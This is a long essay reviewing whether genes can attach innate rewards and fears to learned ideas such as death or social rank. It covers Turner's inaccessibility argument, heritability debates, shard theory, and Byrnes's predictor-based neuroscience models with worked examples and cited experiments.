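Some theorists doubt that the genome can directly attach fear to the idea of dying or reward to the idea of being important, even though death and rank, unlike money, are older than humanity. A brain learns the idea of death, just as it learns the idea of a banknote, and DNA does not specify which neurons will end up representing either.

### An idea with no fixed address

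Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, set out the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. People learn concepts such as "death" or "ranks above me" during life, probably in a cortex whose fine wiring starts out random.
2. The location of a concept, and the pattern of activity that represents it, therefore differ from person to person. Even the broad area that handles language varies.
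3. A hardwired circuit needs a fixed source of input. To frighten a person whenever they think about death, it would have to receive signals from the neurons that represent death.
4. The genome contains no information about which neurons those will be, so it cannot build the circuit.

Turner came to the question through work on AI safety. Before training starts, an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees cannot write a program that will find the system's concept of a tree, because nobody knows which parts of the network will represent it.

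People who think the cortex has inborn content will dispute the first step. Turner replies that a blank cortex would be sufficient for his conclusion but isn't necessary, since concepts could still end up in unpredictable places in a partly structured cortex.

He infers that no inborn circuit detects when a person is thinking about seeking power, their family or cheating on a partner, or when they believe that someone outranks them. He makes an exception for the senses, because their signals arrive by predictable routes. For example, the genome could connect the eye to a crude detector of cute faces that triggers reward.

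Turner's claim is only about what genes wire directly. Genes help to shape the whole adult brain, including all its concepts. For example, nearly everyone develops neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges, but Turner does not count these as directly wired, because they learn this response from what the eyes see.

Turner refers back to an earlier version of the problem in Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, saying something about politics that implies he is stupid. The remark stings, which he attributes to an inborn drive to feel liked and admired. But he can take offence only because he understands Rita, politics, grammar and insinuation, all of which he learned.

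The proposal that the genome wires the relevant neurons to the drive does not explain how it could select them. A learning process might find the connection instead, but Byrnes objects that learning needs a teaching signal. Before a circuit can learn to recognise insults, something else in the brain has to indicate, at least some of the time, that an insult has just occurred.

Turner and Byrnes start from nearly the same premises but reach different conclusions. Turner concludes that inborn circuits don't detect learned ideas. Byrnes is sure that the drive to feel admired is inborn, so he thinks evolution must have solved the grounding problem somehow. He admits that a critic could instead treat the problem as a reason to reject his assumption that the brain learns its concepts from scratch.

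### What could be inborn instead

Even if the genome can't wire a reaction to a concept, a want or a fear could still become nearly universal. For example, an inborn circuit could respond to something simple, and learning could supply the rest. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object and follows it around. In nature this is almost always its mother, but it can be a boot or a box, so the inborn detector can't contain much of a concept of "mother". It still reliably attaches the gosling to one particular bird, whose appearance is not in the genome.

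A hardwired circuit could also exploit regularities in how concepts form. Turner considers the possibility that brains learn edges first, then shapes, then people, and put each at a predictable distance from the last. If so, the circuit might find "person" by its position. One reader of his essay suggested that if the distances between concepts are roughly the same in everyone, and a simple concept such as heat on the elbow has a fixed location, the locations of all the others would follow.

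Turner objects that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the cortex. An inborn circuit that detected the concept "person" by its usual location would miss it in them, yet they care about others as much as sighted people do. He concludes that either the circuit doesn't exist or it isn't what makes people care.

This argument against relying on position alone is good but not decisive. A map of which regions handle which tasks gives little information about where a single concept is, and the concept of a person might move less than the maps suggest. Byrnes accepts that most people's concept of death may form in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to the nearest millimetre, but he doubts that it involves the same neurons. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, so a circuit that took input from the whole patch would probably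 respond to many other ideas too.

The remaining possibility is that the want or fear is not inborn. One participant in the discussion of Turner's essay said they would hate to have an arm turn into a balloon animal, though evolution can hardly have prepared anyone for that. Imagining the consequences is enough to make them hate the idea. Fear of death could arise in the same way, because death prevents people from getting anything else they want. Byrnes also doubts that humans have an inborn fear of death as such.

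Turner first put the chance that the genome had found some way to detect thoughts about other people at under 4 percent. After a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, he gave an 8 percent chance that inborn circuits detect several interesting mental events, then lowered it to 3 percent. He lowered it partly because of a 1950s dispute about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, but Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. The case is a reason to keep investigating a behaviour even after someone has called it innate. But it is weak evidence about concepts, because pecking doesn't require them.

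### Picking out a concept by examples

In the most interesting reply to Turner, a participant in the same discussion suggested that the genome would not need the neurons' addresses. It could store a few crude examples of a thing and, once the brain has matured, connect the inborn reaction to whichever neurons respond most strongly to them. To find the concept of a tree, it might store the equivalent of ten pictures of trees. This could work even if people's concepts differed somewhat, since the examples only have to fit one concept better than the alternatives.

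The same person thought the concept of death could be picked out by examples such as what follows serious illness and pain, what resembles dreamless sleep, and what happens to other creatures when they stop being able to act. These examples would pick out the same concept for someone who believes in ghosts and someone who doesn't. This might also explain why people's values become uncertain in unusual cases, because a handful of examples does not fix a concept's boundaries.

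Suppose the search looks for the concept whose neurons respond most strongly to a set of stored cases, and those cases are an oak, a pine and a palm. Neurons that represent trees respond with strengths of 8, 8 and 7, for a total of 23. Neurons that represent green things respond with 9, 9 and 8, for a total of 26, so the search would pick "green". Adding a frog as a case that should not count would fix this. If the tree neurons respond to the frog with 0 and the green ones with 9, subtracting those responses leaves 23 for trees and 17 for green things. But every rival concept that fits the examples needs another case to exclude it, and an abstract idea has many rivals.

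Turner's more basic objection was that the clues for death, such as "serious illness", are themselves learned concepts, so an inborn circuit has no more access to them than to "death". He granted that some complicated genome could get around this in theory, and he included such schemes in his estimate of 4 to 8 percent. His critic expected only a few things to be inborn in this way, so they disagreed mostly about whether those few include anything abstract.

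Examples work much better when an inborn circuit can recognise them from raw sensation. The brain then needs only a learning rule that strengthens the connections from whichever cortical neurons are active when the circuit fires, so it doesn't have to store pictures or search through its neurons. After enough occasions, the neurons that are active every time have the strongest connections, which gives the same result as a search. Goslings may learn to recognise their mothers in a similar way. On this reading, specifying an idea by examples is the same mechanism as combining a crude trigger with learning.

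A later review of Turner's essay made a related criticism. Genes built elaborate systems for regulating the body before the cortex evolved, and the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concepts are connected to those systems from the start. The reviewer pointed out that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the bodily chemistry of fear.

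Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the genome has access to abstract concepts. The weapon example isn't such evidence, because guns are too new for any gene to have linked them to fear. It shows that learning can connect a new idea to an inborn reaction. It also suggests that such connections form easily, which makes Turner's word "inaccessible" somewhat misleading.

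### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, attacked the argument in October 2022 as a revival of the "blank slate" view of human nature. His first objection was that the genome never has to locate anything in an adult brain. Genes build slightly different bodies and brains, and the variants that work best become more common. If genes needed access to the finished design, he wrote, spines, hearts and immune systems could not exist either.

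Natural selection works without understanding mechanisms, but an embryo still needs a mechanism to build a heart. It uses chemical signals that recur in every embryo, whereas the concept of death depends on what a child happens to experience. Turner asks what sort of developmental process could connect that concept to fear, and the existence of hearts doesn't answer his question.

Miller's second objection was that many values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. The classic way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary:

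$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

Here *r* is the correlation between twins on some trait. If identical twins correlate at 0.60 on a measure of political attitudes and fraternal twins at 0.35, the heritability is 2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.5. The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

Miller concludes that genes shape values far more than Turner's argument allows, because he takes personality and behaviour to reflect what a person or animal finds rewarding. He cited a 2015 analysis of 2,748 publications, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49. The home that twins shared typically made little difference. Personality traits have a heritability of about 0.4. A 2019 analysis of animal behaviour, including aggression, exploration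 and parenting, found an average heritability of 0.24.

Heritability estimates from twin studies may be too high. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that twin studies put the heritability of most traits at 50 percent or more, while studies that look for the genes responsible usually account for only 10 to 20 percent. Some researchers blame the twin method, and others think the missing genes are hard to find because typical studies cover only about 0.1 percent of the genome. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer denies that there is a true figure to find. Still, even a heritability of 10 percent would mean that genes affect values somehow.

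The more important problem is that heritability and innateness are different, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* points out. Having five fingers is inborn, but its heritability is close to zero because most people with fewer lost them in accidents. A trait can also be heritable even if nothing in the genome resembles it. Turner's example is skill at mathematics, which evolution can hardly have selected for directly. Some people may inherit better settings for learning in the brain regions that come to handle mathematics.

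Byrnes finds the twin studies convincing and sees no conflict with learning from scratch. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that people inherit different reward functions and over their lives settle into ways of thinking and acting that suit them. He thinks parents have little lasting influence because they can't see or reward thoughts. A child who enjoys defiance might find a defiant thought rewarding 3,000 times a day, but receives praise only a few times a day and may not like it.

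The models in this report show how an inherited setting could produce a heritable love of rank. Suppose each promotion brings congratulations, which give one person an innate reward of 10 and another a reward of 5. After enough promotions, the idea of promotion has a learned value close to 10 for the first person and 5 for the second. Learning rate would matter too. If the reward is 10 for both, three promotions would give the idea a value of 8.75 for someone with a learning rate of 0.5 and 2.7 for someone with a rate of 0.1. Identical twins would tend to have similar innate rewards and learning rates, though neither genome contains any reference to promotion.

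The effects of genes can be even less direct. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that someone with genes for a small, weak body has more reason to fear aggressive people, and may learn to be more anxious in general.

Miller also argued that if genes only set up a few drives before birth, heritability should fall with age, but the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to 80 percent in adulthood. Byrnes expects heritability to rise with age. A child whose temperament would make authoritarian ideas appealing may never encounter those ideas at home, but probably will as an adult. Innate rewards can also change as the body matures, as sexual desire does at puberty.

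Heritability therefore can't settle whether the genome has access to learned concepts. A commenter on Turner's essay suggested that a gene whose only effect was to change how people think about power would be much better evidence against Turner's view. Such a gene would be hard to recognise because the variants found so far mostly have tiny effects and each tends to influence many traits, so the idea remains untested.

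Miller's critique counts against the view that innate reward consists of a few crude drives that are the same in everybody. Byrnes agrees on this point, and estimates that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. There can't be a separate gene for each of 5,000 likes, including a brand of chocolate, a river and a neighbour. This limits the number of inborn likes but doesn't rule out any particular one.

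### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, built on the inaccessibility argument to propose a theory of where human values come from. If inborn circuits can only detect simple things, they reasoned, then specific values must come from whatever a person was thinking and doing when those circuits fired. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the AI research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active when the friend is nearby.

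David Udell's 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, traces the process from birth. When a baby happens to get a lollipop into its mouth, the sugar sets off an inborn circuit that strengthens whatever brain activity was new in, say, the last 30 seconds. Some of that activity was a response to a red disc in the middle of the visual field, so the baby reaches for the next red disc it sees. If crying makes an adult bring the lollipop closer, the baby learns to cry first. Useless twitches are also strengthened somewhat, but they fade because they don't reliably lead to sugar.

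The theory implies that the desire for rank is a collection of separate wants. Someone who has received smiles and attention after announcing a title at work would come to want titles at work, but might hardly think about them at home. A single stored value for "my title" would not predict that difference. Udell also describes how one want can restrain another. A student who dislikes their own egotism may turn down the most prestigious law school because they expect life there to make it worse. Udell offers no evidence about how the brain would carry out this bargaining between shards.

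Udell admits that the theory has trouble explaining why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older. An adult may realise years later that a decision was wrong, without any new punishment. A crude inborn circuit has no access to this improved understanding, so the theory gives no reason why credit assignment should improve.

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?*, a review based on psychology and neuroscience, finds that the theory describes conditioning well but neglects deliberate attention, imitation and instruction. Another objection in the review is that a dog with the same experiences as a human would have different values. This counts against the view that brain structure matters little, but differences in innate reward would explain much of the difference in values.

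Shard theory only requires that an inborn circuit cannot respond to a learned idea until something the circuit can detect by itself has singled that idea out, and none of the objections refutes this. The title of Turner's essay suggests a stronger claim, that the genome can't reliably make people care about anything abstract, and this goes too far. Goslings become attached to their mothers without an inborn concept of a mother because their surroundings provide a good enough cue at the right time. Whether humans could have an inborn concern for rank or good opinion depends on whether there are equally good cues for those. An inborn circuit has nothing to detect in a banknote, but a person who admires someone may look at them, smile and speak warmly.

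## How inborn reactions train predictors that recognise learned ideas

People jump when a spider runs across the floor, and many also shudder when told there is one behind them. A crude detector in the brainstem could explain the jump, but the shudder depends on language and a learned idea of a spider. Byrnes's answer to the grounding problem is the short-term predictor, which learns to connect such ideas to inborn reactions.

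### A learning circuit with an inborn teacher

*The short-term predictor* (2026), another part of Byrnes's series, gives the example of someone who hears a golfer shout "Fore!" and often gets hit in the face half a second later. Before long the person flinches at the shout. The circuit that learns this has three connections:

- **The context** is the information the circuit can draw on, mainly activity in the cortex. Much of it can be irrelevant.
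- **The output** is the circuit's prediction, in this case a command to flinch.
- **The supervisor** is a signal that arrives a moment later and supplies the correct answer. Here it comes from the inborn reaction to the blow.

The genome only needs to wire up the supervisor and the destination of the predictor's output, which are both in fixed places. Learning finds the useful context signals. The supervisor doesn't need to recognise a golf course, because its signal only has to be correct once the event has happened.

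The simplest version of the rule is:

$$P = \sum_i w_i x_i \qquad\qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(S - P)\,x_i$$

Here *P* is the output, *S* is the supervisor, and *xᵢ* and *wᵢ* are features and weights, as in TD learning. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with the strength of one inborn reaction in place of reward. Byrnes argues that this is faster than learning from reward, because the supervisor gives the output that should have been produced, while a bad reward shows only that something went wrong.

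Suppose a brainstem detector responds to anything small that skitters by triggering a jolt of arousal with a strength of 10, and the learning rate is 0.3. A child meets two spiders in the cellar and a third in the garden.

| Encounter | Output before the correction | Error | New weight of "spider" | New weight of "cellar" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, cellar | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, cellar | 6 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
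| 3, garden | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4.2 |

Anything that brings the idea of a spider to mind now gives an output of 5.9, including a photograph, a motionless spider that the detector would miss, or the words "there's one behind you".

### Predictions that set off the reaction

This output affects the child only if the inborn circuits act on it. Byrnes thinks they usually do, and calls this "defer-to-predictor mode". When the steering subsystem has no clear evidence of its own, it produces the reaction the predictor suggests, and the supervisor becomes a copy of the prediction. The child who hears about the spider therefore gets a jolt of 5.9 without seeing one. In "override mode", the inborn circuits ignore the prediction because they have better information, such as food in the mouth.

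According to *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (2024), deferring to the predictor also lets it learn to predict further ahead. Suppose the child sees a web, which has a weight of 0, and a moment later notices a motionless spider beside it. The output jumps to 5.9, and the inborn circuits defer to it. The earlier output of 0 was 5.9 too low, so the web's weight rises to 1.8. TD learning passes value back to earlier cues in much the same way. Byrnes suggests that if the inborn circuits keep deferring for ten minutes, the predictor can learn to anticipate events up to ten minutes away.

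A reward can strengthen an earlier idea in a single step if the idea is still in mind when the reward arrives, so the learning doesn't have to work backwards a fraction of a second at a time. In one of Byrnes's examples, a person who feels cold goes upstairs to put on a cosy sweater. The idea of the sweater stays in mind for the thirty seconds this takes, so the pleasure of putting it on can strengthen the idea.

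A prediction can cause the reaction it predicts without running out of control, because if the predictor outputs 5.9 and the body produces 5.9, the error is zero and the weights stay the same. The greater danger is that a mistaken prediction will keep confirming itself. Byrnes's solution is an inborn override that ends a reaction that has gone on for a long time with nothing to justify it. If the child sits in the cellar and no spider appears, the override sets the supervisor to 0. The error is −4.2, and the weight of "cellar" falls to 2.9.

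Byrnes illustrates this with a story from the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights when he was at school. A teacher had him stand on top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away, which took about fifteen minutes, and he went on to enjoy working on ladders. Byrnes thinks an inborn circuit forced Burns's body to calm down, and the mismatch retrained predictors in his amygdala. He calls this "speculation piled on top of speculation". He has only worked through the circuit in his head, without simulating it, and a circuit that learns from its own delayed output could in principle oscillate.

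There is better evidence that the brain limits how much fear it learns. Bagley, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enkephalin constrains fear learning via volume transmission to the lateral amygdala*, measured the release of enkephalin, an opioid made by the brain. As animals learned that a sound predicted something unpleasant, the release shifted from the unpleasant event to the sound. Reducing enkephalin at its main source strengthened fear learning. These results do not show that the brain has a timer for ending fear.

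### Keeping the reaction away from daydreams

Suppose the child is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the first spider appears. Under the simple rule, the singer's weight would rise by 3 along with the spider's. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, in which Byrnes extends his theory, suggests two ways the steering subsystem could prevent this.

The first is involuntary attention. The spider detector also triggers an orienting reflex, which turns the eyes and head and makes the cortex attend to what the eyes see. The visual areas that were picturing the singer's dress now have to represent the spider, so the daydream ends. The second is control of the learning rate. Byrnes proposes that this predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see, so α is zero during a daydream. The predictor still produces an output, so an imagined spider can make the child shudder, but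 its weights don't change.

For this to work, the reaction has to outlast the switch of attention, since the daydream is still in mind when the spider appears. A predictor that learned only from what people see would also have trouble learning from conversation. Byrnes allows for several predictors of the same reaction, each with its own context and its own rule for when to learn. One predictor of arousal might learn from vision and another from bodily sensations, and he uses the second to explain how people register the feelings of others.

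Leong and colleagues' experiment makes it plausible that attention determines which features get credit, but it did not involve inborn reactions. Byrnes suspects that acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, helps control attention and perhaps learning rates, but says he doesn't know the details.

### Many predictions or one total

In plain TD learning, a single number sums up how good the future looks. The counterpart in Byrnes's theory is a predictor of valence, the overall judgement of a thought. He thinks this predictor takes up perhaps 20 percent of the extended striatum in rodents, a region that includes part of the amygdala. The theory also includes dozens or hundreds of much smaller predictors for particular reactions, such as salivating, freezing or releasing a stress hormone. This would explain why a cue for food makes a dog salivate and a cue for a shock makes it freeze. *Phasic dopamine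 drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* notes that the TD algorithm does not itself specify what drives such responses.

Byrnes's version of value also differs from the usual one, in which a TD learner adds up future rewards. If a stubbed toe gives a reward of −1 per second, a TD learner treats forty seconds of pain as twice as bad as twenty. Byrnes thinks the brain comes closer to predicting the next signal from the inborn circuits, which would be −1 in both cases. He says he doesn't remember the longer pain as twice as bad. The two methods give the same value when there is only one reward, at the end, as in a game of Go.

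The theories also lead to different expectations in three situations:

| Situation | One total of value | Many predictors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage to a small part of the learned store | All learned wants and fears may weaken | One learned reaction disappears, and the inborn reaction remains |
| The animal is full | A food cue keeps its pull until experience corrects it | The inborn circuits may discount a prediction of food at once |
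| The inborn detector fires at something harmless | Fear fades if only real harm counts as punishment | Fear lasts as long as the detector keeps firing |

The last difference disappears if the TD model counts the detector's signal itself as a punishment.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes tests his theory against changes in bodily need by comparing two experiments on rats. In one, by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, a small stick came out of the wall just before a spray of extremely salty water, and the rats learned to dislike the stick. The researchers then gave them injections that made them feel severely short of salt, for what was meant to be the first time in their lives. When the stick next appeared, the rats ran to it and gnawed it, though they had not yet tasted salt while short of it.

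In the other experiment, by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the rats were thirsty instead, they pressed the lever more than they pulled the chain only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. A stored value explains this result but not the first one.

Byrnes's explanation is that the stick set off a specific prediction of salt, which the inborn circuits could judge by the body's current need. Pressing the lever had only a learned valence, because specific predictions fade when a few seconds or a few extra steps separate an action from its result, while valence persists across longer gaps. Some of Dickinson and Balleine's other results support this. For example, rats that kept pressing a lever for food when full did not then open the food tray, although the tray may have smelled of food.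 Byrnes also concedes that the salt-deprived rats may have generalised from mild salt shortages earlier in life.

Dickinson once ate watermelon on holiday and was later sick from too much wine. The next morning he set out to find more watermelon and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls. In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified his own account, because after gagging on the fruit Dickinson would probably have felt sick just thinking about it. So in people, a thought alone can trigger some specific predictions.

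Most work for money or rank comes long before its reward. Byrnes imagines someone whose crush will date them once they get a proper job. Two months later, as they spell-check a cover letter, the thought of the romance still motivates them, but their heart doesn't race.

### How well the evidence supports each step

Byrnes is most confident about the detectors and the predictors, and less so about attention and learning rates. The evidence is uneven in a similar way:

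| Step | Evidence | Byrnes's own view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crude detector sets off an inborn reaction | Measured in mice | "Rock-solid" |
| An inborn circuit teaches a learned reaction | Measured in rodents | "Rock-solid" |
| A separate group of cells learns each reaction | Plausible | Thinks it fits the evidence, but has no strong proof |
| Inborn circuits switch between deferring and overriding | Guessed | Confident of the outline, but calls the switch a toy model |
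| Attention and learning rates keep out irrelevant thoughts | Guessed | Feels "pretty good" about it |

Han, Suh and Han (2025), in *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning*, tested the first two steps. They showed mice a dark disc that expanded overhead like a diving bird, which made the mice freeze without any training. After five pairings of a tone with the disc, the mice also froze at the tone. When the researchers silenced a group of neurons in the parabrachial nucleus, a part of the brainstem, mice froze at the disc as usual but did not learn to fear the tone.

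After training, the same neurons also responded to the tone, and silencing them during the test reduced the learned freezing. This fits Byrnes's idea that a learned prediction acts through inborn circuits. The neurons stayed active for about a minute after the disc appeared. In that time, attention could move to the threat and then away again, so a teaching signal that lasted this long would need some control over when learning happens.

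The disc reached these neurons through the cortex as well as by an inborn route. It activated cells that project to them from the superior colliculus, where Byrnes thinks many visual detectors are, and from the insular cortex, a region folded deep inside the side of the brain. Han and colleagues found that the insular pathway was essential for learning from the disc but not from electric shocks. In Byrnes's scheme, inborn reactions are supposed to train the cortex. He could treat this part of it as another predictor, as he does for nausea, but something would then have had to train it.

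Other experiments stimulated an inborn defence circuit directly. In *The Dorsolateral Periaqueductal Gray and Its Role in Mediating Fear Learning*, Kincheski, Mota-Ortiz and colleagues (2012) injected a stimulating chemical into the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that coordinates defensive behaviour. The injection taught animals to fear an odour, taking the place of a painful event. According to *Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats*, electrical stimulation of the region can also replace a shock, and drugs that inhibit the region impair fear learning.

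The amygdala is a reasonable place to look for the predictors, because signals about cues and painful events meet there. *Anatomy and computational modeling of networks underlying cognitive-emotional interaction* describes the pain signal as a specific teaching signal, and *A role for midline and intralaminar thalamus in the associative blocking* reports that the basolateral amygdala is critical for learning fear. The basolateral amygdala also seems to be involved in inborn fear. *Subcortico-amygdala pathway processes innate and learned threats* found that mice need activity there to process the looming disc, which they fear without training.

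There is also evidence for separate teaching signals. In *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit*, Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025) studied dopamine neurons that project to the tail (rear end) of the striatum. Male mice needed these neurons to learn that a cue meant danger, but not to learn that a cue meant reward. If the neurons carried a single teaching signal for value, both kinds of learning should have needed them. However, Byrnes explains the tail of the striatum differently from his small predictors, so this result supports the general idea of separate signals better than it supports his account of which brain areas do what.

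Mills, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Amygdalostriatal transition zone neurons encode sustained cue responses to guide defensive behaviors*, studied cells between the amygdala and the striatum. Many of these cells responded for the full 20 seconds of a tone that predicted a shock, whereas amygdala responses often last less than a second. Stimulating the region made mice freeze and avoid the place where they were stimulated. Byrnes expects cells like these to act as predictors. But 56 percent of them carried information about which tone was playing, while fewer than 20 percent tracked freezing or darting. They seem to predict danger in general, while other circuits determine the reaction, which doesn't fit well with the idea that each reaction has its own predictor.

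The inborn supervisor may also be less fixed than the theory suggests. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* found that mice reacted less to the looming disc after seeing it repeatedly without harm, and that the change lasted. Responses in the superior colliculus and periaqueductal gray weakened too. Pairing the disc with a shock quickly restored the fear, but not the responses in those two regions. Repeated harmless exposure can therefore change the inborn reaction itself, and the fear that returned probably depended on learning.

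Hardly any of these experiments involved ideas that people learn through words. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* compared people who received instructions about a threat with people who learned about it from experience. Instructions immediately changed responses in the striatum, prefrontal cortex and periaqueductal gray, but not in the amygdala, where responses tracked experience in both groups. A later study of painful heat, *Instructions and experiential learning have similar impacts on pain*, also found no sign that the amygdala responds to instructions as such, though its design was not ideal for detecting responses to cues.

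Words can therefore trigger bodily reactions, but apparently by a route that bypasses the amygdala. This doesn't contradict Byrnes's theory, because he also places predictors in the striatum and parts of the cortex. But the evidence that inborn reactions train predictors is strongest for the amygdala, and people usually learn of a promotion through words, so the best-supported part of the theory may not explain their reaction to the news.

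## How being well regarded could become rewarding

A predictor can learn to attach an inborn reaction to a thought only if some inborn signal first marks the right occasions. A blow to the face can train a flinch, but it is harder to see what could train a person to enjoy admiration, because admiration happens in someone else's head. In Byrnes's example, Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute. Hearing the same about Fang might feel quite different, though only the name has changed.

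Byrnes proposes an innate reward, which he calls Approval Reward, that we get when someone who matters to us seems pleased with us. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes the circuit that would produce it. The circuit has to detect that another person is there, register roughly how they feel, and turn that into a reward, but it doesn't need an inborn concept of admiration.

### Registering someone else's feelings

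The circuit starts with crude detectors for other people. Nearly all animals behave in special ways towards their own species, such as mating, fighting and herding, so Byrnes is confident these detectors exist. In humans they would respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. He proposes that they all switch on one signal in the steering subsystem, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A short-term predictor learns to switch on the same flag when a person only thinks about someone. Byrnes doesn't know where the flag is, but his best guess is a small group of cells in the hypothalamus. He suggests looking for it by tracing where the brainstem's face detector sends its output.

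Normally, the parts of the cortex that represent feelings have to match signals from the person's own body. Byrnes thinks that the flag then loosens this link for a fraction of a second, while an orienting reflex keeps the rest of the cortex occupied with the other person, say a boss called Zoe. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment will tend to be one it associates with Zoe. If she is rubbing her temples and frowning at a spreadsheet, the feeling will probably be stress.

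Two predictors then respond to Zoe. One learns from what the person sees, and it tracks how Zoe makes them feel. If Zoe bullies her staff, this predictor learns to produce arousal whenever she approaches. The other learns from the cortex's representation of feelings, and only while the person is attending to their own body, so it learns to associate feeling aroused with being aroused. When the cortex briefly represents Zoe's stress, this second predictor responds as if the stress were the person's own, and so tracks how Zoe seems to feel. Byrnes proposes a similar predictor for pleasure.

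He calls this a transient empathetic simulation, though he admits the name may be too grand for a learned association between a person and a feeling. It works only for feelings, because the steering subsystem has circuits for pleasure, pain and arousal but none for things like saxophones. If you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the steering subsystem can't use that information.

A predictor trained on your own pleasure can misjudge other people's. Byrnes describes an 8-year-old boy who begs Byrnes to watch him beat the boss in a video game. Byrnes watches and says that he still doesn't care, but the boy beams and thanks him. On Byrnes's account, winning delights the boy, so the boy's brain associates delight with whoever is watching.

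### The sign and size of the reward

Other people's pleasure is not always welcome, so Byrnes adds a friend-or-enemy setting that fixes whether it counts as good or bad. The person's own bodily arousal on noticing the other fixes how much it counts. He presents the circuit as a diagram, but a simple formula captures the idea:

$$\text{reward} = F \times A \times P$$

Here *P* is the other person's apparent pleasure, which is negative if they seem displeased. *F* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *A* is the arousal, which Byrnes treats as a measure of how much is at stake. With made-up numbers, the circuit gives these rewards:

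| Other person | *F* | *A* | *P* | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour, delighted | +1 | 1 | +4 | +4 |
| Boss, delighted | +1 | 3 | +4 | +12 |
| Boss, disappointed | +1 | 3 | −4 | −12 |
| Rival, delighted | −1 | 3 | +4 | −12 |
| Rival, disappointed | −1 | 3 | −4 | +12 |

The boss's delight is three times as rewarding as the neighbour's, although the person considers both equally friends. Byrnes used to think the reward grew with how much the person admired the other. He changed his mind partly because people react strongly to approval from a boss they only mildly like. Byrnes's 9-year-old craves his parents' admiration but hardly cared when a 4-year-old idolised him. Some of the arousal may be inborn, such as a reaction to very tall people, and some comes from learning who can affect one's life.

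### From their pleasure to their pleasure in you

As described so far, the circuit rewards a person for any friend's happiness, which is closer to compassion than to a wish for admiration. Byrnes argues that the same circuit also produces the wish for admiration, because of when it is most active.

He thinks the brainstem has a detector for eye contact. Someone who looks you in the eye is almost certainly thinking about you, whereas someone whose voice you hear across the room may not know you exist. Someone who turns to face you, even in sunglasses, or walks up and says "hey" is almost certainly thinking about you too. Detectors for being watched are probably ancient, since a hiding mouse should run once a fox turns towards it. Eye contact also raises arousal, so the circuit tends to fire most strongly when the other person's feelings are about you.

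The learning rule from the TD models shows how this could shape what someone wants. Suppose a friend's pleasure gives you a reward of 10 when she is looking at you and 1 when she is laughing at something across the room. You have the idea "she is pleased" both times, but "her pleasure is about me" only when she is looking at you. After enough experience, the first idea has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 9. You would then work much harder to impress your friend than to cheer her up.

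In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person is not thinking about you |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | Approval Reward: you want them to like you and give you credit | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with them | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer |

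This would give the dopamine models the innate reward they lacked, one that arrives within seconds of the news of a promotion. Each person who offers congratulations face to face would trigger a reward, and some of the credit would go to the title. But the title could also get credit for friendliness it did not cause, as with the colleague who was warm to everyone.

If one circuit drives both compassion and the wish for admiration, people with more of one should have more of the other, but Byrnes's impression is that the two vary fairly independently. He explains this by differences in when the circuit fires. Someone who barely reacts to a distant voice but does react to eye contact will mostly learn to want admiration. Someone who reacts strongly to distant voices, and finds eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it, will mostly learn compassion. He suggests that this second pattern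 is common in autism. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any mixture of the two traits would fit. It does predict that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion, though Byrnes says he hasn't checked this.

### Approval from people who aren't there

People also enjoy compliments by email, and can feel pleased an hour later when they realise that a puzzling remark was praise. A learned value alone would not sustain this pleasure, because that value would fade by extinction if imagining a friend's admiration never brought any reward.

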